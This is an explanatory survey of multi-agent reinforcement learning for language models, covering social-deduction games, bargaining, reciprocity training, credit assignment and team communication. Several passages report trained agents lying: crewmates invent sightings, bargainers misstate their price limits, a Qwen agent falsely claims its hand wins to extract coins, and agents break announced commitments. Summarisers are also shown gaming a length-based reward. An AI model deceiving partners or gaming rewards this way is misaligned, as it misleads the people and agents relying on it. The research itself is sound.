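One crewmate stays fixed while the others train. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. In other runs, they waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. Both conventions won nearly every game at first, but they would fail against an impostor that had adapted to them, or with a crewmate that didn't follow them. A fixed crewmate doesn't adopt new conventions, so they stop working. Training also penalizes moving too far from RWKV's original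 language.

### What the crewmates learned

Without training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter version both won less than 20% of their games. RL with only the game's own rewards raised the win rate considerably, but it didn't teach the model to find the impostor. Even a model that had already learned to listen soon went back to voting for every player with equal probability when trained this way.

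Adding the listening loss brought another large improvement, and adding the speaking reward brought a fairly small one. The model trained with RL, the listening loss and the speaking reward won about twice as often as the model trained with RL alone. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the small effect of the speaking reward to the fact that models without it often shared their suspicions anyway, so a model that had learned to judge the evidence better also had more useful things to say. Listening training also improved accuracy at naming the impostor more than a larger model size did. It raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.20 to 0.62 and that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 0.22 to 0.65.

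After several rounds of training against impostors that were also learning, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% in three separate runs. These are very small models by 2026 standards, so the differences between the rewards are more informative than the win rates. Using a somewhat newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from rewarding correct guesses about hidden roles. In Werewolf, the model's score for identifying the wolves (1 is perfect) rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third, when it had much more discussion to draw on.

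The untrained RWKV model rambled and invented a wider story around the game. The trained crewmates accused players by name, which usually made others more likely to vote against the accused. They also gave evidence, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body was in that room, but they often made it up. Impostors learned to copy the crewmates' way of speaking and to accuse someone else in return. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, which sometimes helped the impostor.

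### Can reward make a listener believe a liar?

The listening loss never rewards a crewmate for believing a false accusation, because the simulator compares each crewmate's answer with the true impostor. If impostors often accuse innocent players in a certain way, training teaches crewmates to distrust accusations of that kind.

Crewmates can give false evidence for a correct accusation. Suppose they often claim to have seen a murder that they didn't see, and the player they name is the impostor 80% of the time. A listener with no other information does best to give the accused player a 0.8 probability of being the impostor. Training therefore rewards the listener for trusting these claims, even though the speakers are lying about what they saw. It also rewards the speaker whenever the lie moves beliefs towards the right player. The listener learns how well a claim predicts the impostor's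 identity, not whether the claim is true.

Like the false Seer in Werewolf, an impostor can exploit this trust by inventing a sighting in the same words, until the crewmates are trained to counter it. Sarkar and colleagues warn that the crewmates' readiness to say whatever is most convincing could be dangerous outside the game. In principle, a simulator that records where everyone was could also penalise invented sightings, but their reward doesn't do this.

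Reward can teach a model to mislead. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter relative of Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to play the Minion, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf wins. The Minion picked an innocent player and received a reward when the others voted against that player. The rate of votes against the chosen player rose for all five models they trained, by between 2.1% and 28.7%. The gains in guessing hidden roles were more consistent, probably because a correct guess doesn't depend on how other players react.

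*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compared 18 models in a game with the same premise as Sarkar and colleagues' and found that those trained with RL were much better at producing deception than at detecting it. The models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that RL caused the gap. Still, the gap is a good reason to train listening explicitly, as Sarkar and colleagues did.

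### When the reward is a private profit

The crewmates in Among Us all want the same result, whereas a buyer and a seller both want a deal but at different prices. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for its own profit. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously exchange messages and price offers. They have a deal once the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, and the final price is halfway between the two.

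Training the seller alone raised the average price by 35% or 47% of the total gain available from the trade, depending on the RL algorithm. With the 47% rise, the average price was higher than the item's value to the buyer, so the buyer lost money on average. Trained agents also became less honest about the lowest or highest price they could accept. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and the ratings fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers. The reward had no term for lying, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

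The trained buyer had evidently learned to get better prices by talking, because its price advantage almost disappeared when the experimenters blocked the messages. The trained seller relied on aggressive offers instead. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the agents closed fewer deals and lost up to 14% of the total gain available.

These agents met only once and had no reason to protect a reputation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether RL leads to cooperation when agents meet again.

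### Ten coins and a private hand

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. They called the actions A and B so that the models couldn't simply recall advice about a famous game. In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each knows what the items are worth to the other.

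Trust-and-Split adds conversation. In each round, both players get a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If the requests are $p_a$ and $p_b$, player $a$ receives

$$\frac{10\,p_a}{\max(10,\; p_a + p_b)}$$

coins. Both hands and both requests become public before the next round, so each player can find out whether the other lied.

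Suppose Alice has the winning hand and asks for all ten coins. If Bob asks for none, Alice gets 100 points and Bob gets 0. If Bob also asks for ten, they receive five coins each, which gives Alice 50 points and Bob 5. In a single round, Bob therefore gains 5 points by asking for ten, while Alice loses 50. Over many rounds, each player has the winning hand about half the time, so each averages 50 points per round if the player with the winning hand always gets all ten coins, and 27.5 if both always ask for ten.

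Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, using a version of GRPO in which each agent maximised its own reward. Average rewards ended at the level of greedy play in all three games, although every model had been more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma before training. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other their hands truthfully but still asked for all the coins. The honest messages made no difference because neither agent's request depended on them.

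The honesty didn't last when lying could earn a higher reward. The researchers trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to take advantage of the larger model. In some rounds it had scissors against rock but claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

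*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports that communication strengthens whatever disposition an agent already has, rather than always making it more cooperative.

### Training for reciprocity

One simple remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both payoffs. Agents trained this way almost reached the maximum with each other, but greedy agents took advantage of them. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that an earlier group had developed for small networks. An advantage is the amount by which an agent's later reward exceeds a baseline, here the average of other games with the same sequence of hands. For Alice, training in round $t$ uses the credit

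$$C_t = A_t^{\text{Alice}} + \beta\gamma\, A_t^{\text{Bob}} \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^{\text{Alice}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary one. The second makes Bob's advantage count for or against Alice's action, depending on how well Alice has done in earlier rounds. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this effect, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. In Trust-and-Split, $\beta$ was 2 and $\gamma$ was 0.96.

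Say Alice has the losing hand and asks for no coins. She gives up 5 points and Bob gains 50, or $-0.05$ and $+0.5$ after the division by 100 that the researchers apply to rewards. Ignore the effects on later rounds, and suppose that the sum over Alice's past rounds is $+0.3$. Her credit is then

$$-0.05 + 2 \times 0.96 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.24,$$

so training makes her restraint more probable. If her earlier rounds went badly and the sum is $-0.3$, the credit is about $-0.34$, and restraint becomes less probable. With ordinary MARL it would be $-0.05$ in both cases. Alice thus learns to be generous when things have gone well for her and to hold back when they haven't, so a partner that is also learning discovers that treating her fairly pays. Training requires access to Bob's rewards, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player sees.

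The following table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with Qwen2.5-7B and eight training runs for each method.

| Training | Playing with its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (ordinary MARL) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment recovers much of the benefit of cooperation and loses little to a greedy opponent. Its average score of 41.6 includes two of eight runs that ended in greed. If those two scored about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The successful agents asked for nearly ten coins with a winning hand and nearly none with a losing one. An agent that holds rock can't tell whether its hand wins without learning something about the other's hand, so the messages must have carried true information most of the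 time.

The researchers then froze these agents and trained new ones against them with ordinary MARL. The new agents learned to cooperate because greed didn't earn them more. This is better evidence of robustness than the table, since the new agents could have learned to exploit a weakness. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

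In half of the training games, on average, agents also played against earlier versions of themselves. This variety kept them from becoming greedy in Split No-Comm, but without the extra term in the formula, every run became greedy in all three games. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary RL can lead to cooperation if agents train against diverse enough partners. Earlier copies of one agent may be too similar to each other to provide that diversity.

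It is unclear how widely Advantage Alignment works. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings with another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed text. They also tested only two-player games.

### What each reward leaves unguarded

Sarkar and colleagues' speaking reward measures how far a message moves listeners' beliefs towards the correct answer. The feedback is precise, but the answer must be known during training, which is easy in a game and rarely possible in a real dispute. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the speaker's evidence is true, so a speaker can earn it by inventing evidence for the right answer.

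Piche and colleagues' reward measures points over ten rounds with a partner that is also learning. It doesn't require a correct answer for each message, but it gives the same credit to every word an agent produces in a round, in both its message and its request for coins. Truthfulness matters only through its effect on the points, so falsehoods that don't lower the points can go uncorrected. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), for example, Llama-based agents played a game about ordering cheap or expensive meals and broke their announced commitments in 98.4% of trials, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points, close to the 3 that everyone gets when all choose cheap, so a reward based on points would do little to discourage this.

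Advantage Alignment also gives little protection to partners that don't retaliate. Its agents learned to keep a bargain with partners that would punish them for breaking it, but they took more than their share from unconditional cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, the agents earned 44.9 points per round and the cooperators earned 37.1. In Split No-Comm, the gap was larger, at 134 to 102.7.

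## How does FAMA train language models to coordinate, and who gets credit for a team's success?

The bargaining agents in Trust-and-Split each earned their own points, so their scores showed which player had done well. A cooperative team often earns a single shared reward, which gives little information about what any one member or message contributed. FAMA (Functionally-Aligned Multi-Agents) is an early system that trains language models for this kind of teamwork. Slumbers, Mguni, Shao and Wang introduced it in 2023 in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Optimised Coordination in Textual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

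FAMA's name refers to the gap between knowing what words mean and knowing how a particular environment works. A language model has learned what a door is, but it may not have learned that the command "toggle" opens one in a certain game, or that two agents can't stand in the same doorway. FAMA closes this gap by fine-tuning the model online, on games the agents play during training rather than on a fixed set of recordings. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Huang and Pompili, 2024) describes two other parts of FAMA, a centralised critic and messages between the agents in ordinary language.

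### Turning a language model into a policy

FAMA extends GLAM, a method for training a single agent. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses GLAM in BabyAI-Text, a small grid world that the agent sees only through text. The agent gets a goal such as "pick up the red box", a description of the part of the grid in front of it, and a choice of six actions, including turning, moving forward and picking something up. It gets no reward until it completes the task.

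A model that writes its next action freely may produce a sensible sentence that the game can't carry out. GLAM therefore takes each legal action in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it as the next piece of text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Verco*, use the same procedure for a team. If an action $u$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, and the prompt contains an observation $o$ and the messages $m$ from the other agents, then

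$$P(u \mid o, m) = \prod_{j=1}^{N} P(w_j \mid o, m, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}), \qquad \pi(u \mid o, m) = \frac{P(u \mid o, m)}{\sum_{u'} P(u' \mid o, m)}.$$

Suppose Bob, an agent in a shared kitchen, can pick up the tomato, pick up the bowl or wait. The model gives the words "pick up the" a combined probability of 0.144, and then gives "tomato" 0.5 and "bowl" 0.25. Multiplying these gives 0.072 for the tomato and 0.036 for the bowl. The model gives "wait" 0.012. The three probabilities add up to 0.12, and dividing each by 0.12 gives Bob a 0.6 probability of picking up the tomato, 0.3 of picking up the bowl and 0.1 of waiting.

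Now Alice, the other cook, sends the message "I'm getting the tomato, please take the bowl". The program adds it to Bob's next prompt and scores the same three actions again, with no need to train Bob to understand Alice. If the message lowers "tomato" to 0.1 and raises "bowl" to 0.65, Bob takes the bowl with probability 0.78 and the tomato with probability 0.12.

This scoring favours short actions. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token action scores 0.64 and an eight-token action only 0.17, even when the longer one is just as sensible. TWOSOME, another single-agent method, adjusts the scores to reduce this effect.

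The scores define a policy that RL can improve. Because the policy is the language model, training changes the model's weights, and the model's general knowledge lets it learn from fewer games than a network trained from scratch.

### What FAMA adds for a team

A critic that estimates future reward from Bob's observations alone will often be wrong, because Bob can't see everything that affects the reward. For example, he may be walking towards the tomato that Alice, just outside his field of view, is about to pick up. A centralised critic also receives Alice's observations, so it can predict the collision and avoid attributing an already likely result to Bob's last step. The team needs this critic only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations and the messages it receives.

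Sun and colleagues list two test environments for FAMA, BabyAI-Text and Traffic Junction. Traffic Junction is the driving task on which CommNet's cars learned to exchange vectors. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) notes that a human supervisor can read FAMA's messages directly.

FAMA's messages are less flexible than "communication in natural language" suggests, though. Li and colleagues explain that its communication module picks from a set of messages written in advance and can't learn from interaction with the environment. Rewards therefore tune FAMA's actions, but people decide what it can say. If the list contains "I am turning left" but not "I'll wait for you", training can't add the second message. A fixed list does prevent language drift, and it keeps the number of possible messages small, which matters for working out which agents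 deserve credit.

### Verco trains the messages separately

Li and colleagues wanted agents to write their own messages, but they saw three obstacles to training them to do this by reward. There are too many possible messages to explore. Text is also discrete, so the error can't be backpropagated from listener to speaker as it was in DIAL. And agents that see different parts of a kitchen may well send conflicting suggestions, such as each telling the other to fetch the tomato.

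Their system, Verco, avoids all three by learning to write messages from a teacher model. During some practice games, GPT-4 receives every agent's observations and writes a message of at most ten words for each one to send to its teammate. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, then learns through ordinary supervised learning to produce the same message from one agent's observation. Afterward, the message component stays frozen, and RL trains only the component that scores actions.

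Both components use the same copy of LLaMA. What differs is a small set of extra weights for each, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a large weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

An original matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the addition has only 65,536. Verco loads one addition to write messages and another to choose actions, so training the second can't damage the first. The critic is a small network on top of the same model, and everything fits on a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory.

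The action component learns with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used RL algorithm that limits how much one batch of games can change the policy. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(u)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u)},$$

where $A$ is the advantage, with the critic's estimate as the baseline. The "clip" function replaces values outside the stated range with the nearest limit. If a good action had a probability of 0.3 and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.36. This protects the model from drawing a large conclusion from a few lucky games.

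The test is a text version of Overcooked in a kitchen of 7 by 7 cells, where two agents make salads and each sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it. A correct dish earns 1 point and chopping the right ingredient earns 0.2. The penalties are 0.1 for delivering a wrong item, 0.01 for a collision and 0.001 for each time step. In one map, the agents share a room and can get in each other's way. In the other, a table separates them, and they have to pass ingredients across it.

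Verco collected more reward in both kitchens than three other methods: TWOSOME, which fine-tunes a language model but has no messages, and CommNet and an ordinary PPO policy, which don't use a language model. It also finished its salads sooner. The recorded games make it fairly clear that the messages helped. In the shared room, the silent agents both went for the tomato, while Verco's agents told each other to fetch different things. In the divided kitchen, Alice reminded Bob to put the tomatoes on the table, and he might not otherwise have known she needed them. GPT-4, which wasn't trained on the task, often failed it, although a current model would probably do better.

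This is good evidence that Verco's complete method works in these kitchens, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from communication itself. GPT-4 could see both halves of the kitchen when it wrote the training messages, and many of them amount to instructions. LLaMA may have learned some of GPT-4's planning and be passing it to the other agent in its messages. The comparison also doesn't include FAMA, so it doesn't show whether free wording is better than a good list.

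The student can also learn only so much from a teacher that sees more than it does. Suppose GPT-4 tells Alice to ask for the bowl because Bob is standing next to it. If Alice can't see Bob, her observation looks the same whether or not the request is useful, so LLaMA can only learn which message is most common in situations that look like hers. The labels also come from games played by agents that hadn't yet learned to cook, so the frozen message component may have been trained on few examples of the later stages that a skilled team reaches.

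Verco's critic uses less information than FAMA's. It estimates an agent's future reward from that agent's own observation, without the other agent's observation or even the messages. If Alice promises to pass Bob a tomato, the critic's estimate for Bob doesn't change, even though his prospects have improved.

### The bystander's share

Suppose there is a third agent, Carol, who can't cook and only sends encouragement. Alice always takes the tomato. Bob takes the bowl half the time and the tomato otherwise, and the team gets its salad (a reward of 1) only if he takes the bowl. If the team makes four attempts, the simplest way to judge them is to subtract the average reward, 0.5, from each attempt's reward and credit every agent with the difference.

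| Attempt | Bob takes | Carol writes | Team reward | Credit for everyone | Bob's counterfactual credit | Carol's counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | "Good luck!" | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Tomato | "Good luck!" | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Tomato | "Stay focused!" | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Bowl | "Good luck!" | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

When every agent gets the same credit, "Good luck!" totals +0.5 and "Stay focused!" totals −0.5. Training therefore makes Carol more likely to wish the others luck, although neither message affected anything.

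The error averages out over many attempts. Each of Carol's messages will appear in successes roughly in proportion to how often she sends it, so its average credit will approach zero. But the typical error in the average shrinks slowly, as $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ attempts, which is 0.25 after four, 0.05 after a hundred and 0.005 after ten thousand. Every attempt requires several language models to play a complete game, so a designer would like to learn sooner that Carol doesn't affect the outcome.

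The last two columns use a counterfactual baseline, a method that Foerster (2018), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed for small networks. It compares what happened with what would have happened, on average, if one agent had acted differently and the others had not:

$$A_i = Q(h, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q\big(h, (a'_i, a_{-i})\big).$$

Here $Q$ is a centralised critic's estimate of the team's future reward, $h$ is everything the agents have seen and done, $h_i$ is agent $i$'s part of it, $a$ is the joint action and $a_{-i}$ is what everyone except agent $i$ did. The team's result in the first attempt is 1. If Bob had followed his usual policy, he would have taken the bowl half the time and the team's average result would have been 0.5, so his credit is +0.5. Replacing Carol's message with any other leaves the result at 1, so her credit is exactly zero after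 a single attempt.

Alice's "please take the bowl" works only by changing what Bob does next. To credit that message, the critic must also estimate how Bob would have responded to silence or to "please take the tomato", rather than hold his *later* choice fixed.

Counterfactual credit can also be too strict. Suppose Alice and Carol both warn Bob about a wet floor, and either warning would have been enough for him to avoid it. Removing either warning alone changes nothing, so neither earns credit, even though together they prevented a fall. Alice's warning earns credit only when Carol stays quiet. The method measures how much a message adds to what the other agents do, which isn't quite what people mean by a contribution.

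Summing over alternatives is the bigger difficulty for language models. Bob has two actions and FAMA's agents have a prepared list of messages, so a critic could check every possibility. A model that writes freely with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens can produce more than $10^{51}$ different ten-token messages. A designer can sample a few alternatives instead, but each requires another estimate or another game.

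Another solution is to give each agent its own reward. Sarkar and colleagues did this with their speaking reward in Among Us, but it required knowing who the impostor was. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such rewards take careful work for every role and can give the agents conflicting incentives. For example, a programmer agent rewarded for clean output might rewrite a function and break another agent's code that expected the old format.

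### One score for the whole team

Liu and colleagues therefore accept the shared score and try to make it less noisy. Their method, MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation), appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. It adapts GRPO, the method without a critic that Yan and colleagues used for Diplomacy, to a team whose members may each have their own weights. For each task, every agent writes a group of $G$ responses. The program combines them into $G$ joint solutions, scores each solution and computes

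$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_t^{(k)},$$

where $R_t^{(g)}$ is the total reward of attempt $g$ from turn $t$ to the end. Each agent $i$ then changes its weights $\theta_i$ to increase

$$J(\theta_i) = E\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat{A}_t^{(g)} \log \pi_{\theta_i}\big(a_{i,t}^{(g)} \mid h_{i,t}^{(g)}\big)\right].$$

The advantage has no agent index, so FAMA belongs in the "credit for everyone" column, and Carol would receive the same credit as her teammates. The researchers also set the KL penalty to zero to let the models change more freely, so it would not pull her back towards her original behaviour.

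The experiments used MAGRPO to train pairs of small models (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters each) to write two parts of one text. In the first task, one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other writes a detailed one. In the second, the agents expand a paper's abstract into an introduction, with one covering the background and the other the method. The trained agents work at the same time and don't see each other's text. The other methods in this table rely on prompts alone. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward.

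| Method | Response time | Summaries | Introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes everything | about 6.6 s | 36.7 | 44.9 |
| Two models, no communication | 2.1 s | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| Second model reads the first one's text | 4.3 s | 21.7 | 87.7 |
| Both read each other's drafts and revise | 4.3 s | 22.3 | 76.6 |
| MAGRPO, no communication | 2.1 s | 94.5 | 93.1 |

When the untrained models wrote introductions, letting the second model read the first's text raised their score for consistent style from 64.2 to 97.8. MAGRPO's agents reached 96.2 in half the time without reading each other's text, because they had learned during training what to expect from each other. Agents trained together on one kind of task may not need to communicate much.

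The summaries are weaker evidence than the jump from about 23 to 94.5 suggests, because the reward doesn't measure accuracy. It depends on whether the two texts have suitable lengths, how many words they share, and how many transition words such as "however" they contain. Most of the improvement came from the length measure, which rose from 25.9 for the untrained pair to 98.7 after training. The result shows that training taught the models to score well on this reward, but a reader might not prefer their summaries.

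In these tasks there is only one round of writing. When a team works over several turns, sampling becomes expensive. To compare $K$ alternatives at every turn, a method has to continue each of the first $K$ attempts in $K$ ways, and each of those in $K$ more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, count the responses that $n$ agents must write for a task of $H$ turns:

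$$N = \frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}.$$

Two agents with four alternatives per turn need 8 responses for a task of one turn, 40 for two turns, 680 for four and 174,760 for eight. In theory, the benefit also grows, since by the paper's calculation the variance of the training signal at turn $t$ (counted from zero) falls in proportion to $1/K^{H-t}$. But this assumes that all the continuations give independent estimates, which is optimistic because thousands of them share the same opening move.

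### A critic that reads everyone's history

In the 2025 work, the team argued that centralised critics scale badly to the enormous number of possible prompts and responses that language models deal with. By January 2026 they had built one anyway. CoLLM-CC trains a critic $V$ that reads the joint history $\mathbf{h}_t$, meaning the prompts and responses of all the agents so far. After each turn, the training signal is

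$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}_{t+1}) - V(\mathbf{h}_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in that turn and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. In words, the signal is how much better the team's prospects look after the turn than they did before.

In a simple example, two agents write a program over three turns and get a reward of 1 if it passes its tests at the end. The critic estimates the chance of success at 0.4 before they start, 0.7 after the first turn and 0.6 after the second, and the program then passes. With $\gamma = 1$, the three turns get credits of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. A method that compares only the final reward with an average reward of 0.4 would give each turn +0.6, including the second, which lowered the estimated chance of success. The critic also provides its signal without playing out a tree of alternative continuations.

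Liu and colleagues compared the centralised critic with CoLLM-DC, in which each agent has a separate critic that reads only its own history, and with Monte Carlo methods, which learn from the results of complete attempts, as MAGRPO does. On writing tasks, which are short and give frequent rewards, all three did about equally well. On coding tasks with rare rewards and on longer tasks in Minecraft, the centralised critic was best. The Monte Carlo methods needed far more samples, and the separate critics had difficulty reaching stable estimates.

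The separate critics probably fail because each one uses only its own agent's history. Suppose Alice writes a helper function and Bob writes the program that calls it. Alice's history may be identical in two attempts, one of which succeeds while the other fails because Bob made a mistake. Her critic can only average over Bob's behavior, which keeps changing because he is learning too. In theory, either kind of critic gives the right signal on average once its estimates have converged, but in practice the separate critics' estimates may never converge.

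Centralised critics of this kind can identify the turn that helped but not the agent who made the difference, because $\delta_t$ in the formula above is the same for every agent. If Carol writes "Good luck!" in the turn in which Bob fixes a bug, both of them get credit for the fix. To separate them, the program could give the critic a copy of the history with Carol's message replaced and see whether the estimate changes. That would take much less computation than playing more games, but the critic would have to be accurate about histories that never happened.

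### A critic that answers in words

A language model can also be the critic. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) uses a language model to divide the team's reward among the agents. The shares are ordinary numbers that can be used to train the agents in the usual way. In the kitchen example, such a critic might divide a reward of 1 into 0.5 for Alice, 0.5 for Bob and 0 for Carol.

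LangMARL, a framework from April 2026, assigns credit in words instead of numbers. Each agent has a written policy in its prompt, such as "Fetch the nearest ingredient, then tell your partner what you have". A centralised critic, also a language model, reviews the team's games and writes down what each agent did well or badly. For Bob it might write, "You went for the tomato after Alice had announced she was getting it." LangMARL then uses these judgements to revise the written policies, without changing the models' weights.

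Sun and colleagues review two earlier steps in this direction. In Retroformer, a single-agent method, a smaller model learns from the reward how to write useful feedback for a larger model whose weights stay fixed. A system by Guo and colleagues uses a language-model critic and a language-model coordinator for a team.

Verbal credit is attractive when a developer has no access to a model's weights. A person can also read the revised policy and delete a bad rule, which nobody can do with a change to seven billion weights. A sentence of criticism can carry much more information than a score of +0.5 because it can explain what Bob should have done instead.

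The weakness is that the critic's explanation may be wrong. Counterfactual credit gives Carol zero because changing her message leaves the result unchanged, and the group average gives her zero in the long run because luck evens out. A critic has neither safeguard, so it could wrongly credit her "Good luck!" for a win and recommend more messages like it. Replaying some games without the praised message would be a sensible way to test the critic's claims. Written rules are also less precise than weights for some purposes, since it is hard to write a rule that makes Bob take the bowl with probability 0.78.

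Estimates of credit can be useful even when they aren't used for training. DyLAN, a framework for teams of language models that get no further training, scores each agent's importance while the team is working on a problem and uses the scores to decide which agents stay on the team.

### What such training costs and where it carries over

Training with a centralised critic is practical when one developer controls all the agents and can run many automatically scored attempts. The developer must collect every agent's prompts and responses, which would not be possible if, for example, the agents belonged to two companies that were negotiating with each other and kept their records private. The critic's input also grows with the number of agents. If each of four agents has a history of 32,000 tokens, the critic has to process 128,000 tokens at every turn. For two small models on a short task,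 the critic may not be worth building, since the simple group average did just as well in the writing experiments.

Once training ends, the team runs without the critic. Under decentralised execution, each agent must be able to act on its own prompt, its own record of the conversation and any messages it has received. CoLLM-CC therefore keeps the agents' stored histories separate, even during training. In Verco, messages have to arrive before anyone acts, so a slow connection delays every agent in the kitchen. MAGRPO's writers can run on separate machines with no connection between them.

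It is uncertain how far these methods carry over to larger tasks. Scoring every legal action works well with the six commands in BabyAI-Text, but a software project or an office has no such list of actions. Methods that treat a whole response as one action don't have this restriction. Programming is probably their most promising use, because tests provide a reward that is harder to satisfy with superficial tricks than a count of transition words. But a team might take hundreds of turns to finish a large project, too many to sample alternatives at each one. A critic should help most in such long tasks, but its estimates also become less reliable the further away the end of the task is.

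There are also few tests of coordination in long, open-ended tasks. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Agents on Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Game Worlds*, point out that current evaluations focus on short interactions, open-ended tasks for a single agent, or highly structured tasks for several agents. MAGRPO's writing tasks, for example, last only one round. Tessera's group built a benchmark called Alem, in which agents have to coordinate in open-ended, procedurally generated game worlds.

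Teams that train together also pick up habits that work only within the team. MAGRPO's two summarisers learned to write summaries whose lengths fit each other. If one were paired with a model that writes much longer summaries, the new pair could lose most of its score even if both wrote well. One partner could ask the other in ordinary language for a shorter summary, but MAGRPO's summarisers never learned to send such requests.

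## How does LangGround give small trained agents a language people can read?

An agent that can ask for what it needs in ordinary language depends less on habits it shares with its training partners. But FAMA, Verco and MAGRPO put a language model inside every agent, which is slow and takes a lot of computing power for something like a team of small robots. LangGround uses a language model only to prepare training data. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), a different group from Verco's, introduced it in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*. The trained agents are small networks that exchange lists of numbers, as the CommNet cars did, but training arranges those numbers so that a program can look up a matching English sentence.

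### A library of GPT-4's messages

LangGround's agents learn two cooperative tasks. In the first, three predators search a 5 by 5 grid for a prey that doesn't move. A game ends when all three have reached the prey, or after 20 steps. In the easier version, each predator sees its own cell and the neighbouring ones. In the harder version, it sees only its own cell, so it can't notice the prey until it reaches the prey's cell.

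The second task simulates a rescue mission in which agents Alpha, Bravo and Charlie must find and defuse five bombs in five connected rooms. Defusing a bomb takes up to three coloured wire cutters, used in the right order, and each agent carries only two of the three colours. The predators mainly need to share what they see, while the rescuers also need to say where they are going and ask for help.

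GPT-4 plays the game first, through a program that turns each agent's observation into English by filling in sentence templates. The program adds the messages the agent's teammates sent in the previous round and prompts GPT-4 for an action and a message. It then searches the reply for keywords to identify the action, and carries it out if the rules allow it. If they don't, the program returns the reason. When an agent called Alpha tried to go from Room 3 to Room 5, for example, it returned a message that the rooms weren't adjacent. The prompts include the rules but give no advice on how to coordinate or what to communicate.

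The program stores each message under the observation and action that went with it. If a predator at position (0, 3) can't see the prey and moves down, the message might be "moving down from (0, 3)". The libraries are small, with 1,893 entries for the harder predator task, 2,493 for the easier one and 2,550 for the rescue task. The rescue entries came from 50 games. An embedding model from OpenAI converts every message into 256 numbers.

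### Two losses for one small network

In the next stage, small agents learn the same tasks by RL, without GPT-4. Their structure is much like IC3Net's, including the gate that controls whether an agent sends a message. At each step, an agent's network updates its memory and uses it to choose an action and produce a message vector $c$ of 256 numbers. Each agent then takes into account the average of the team's vectors.

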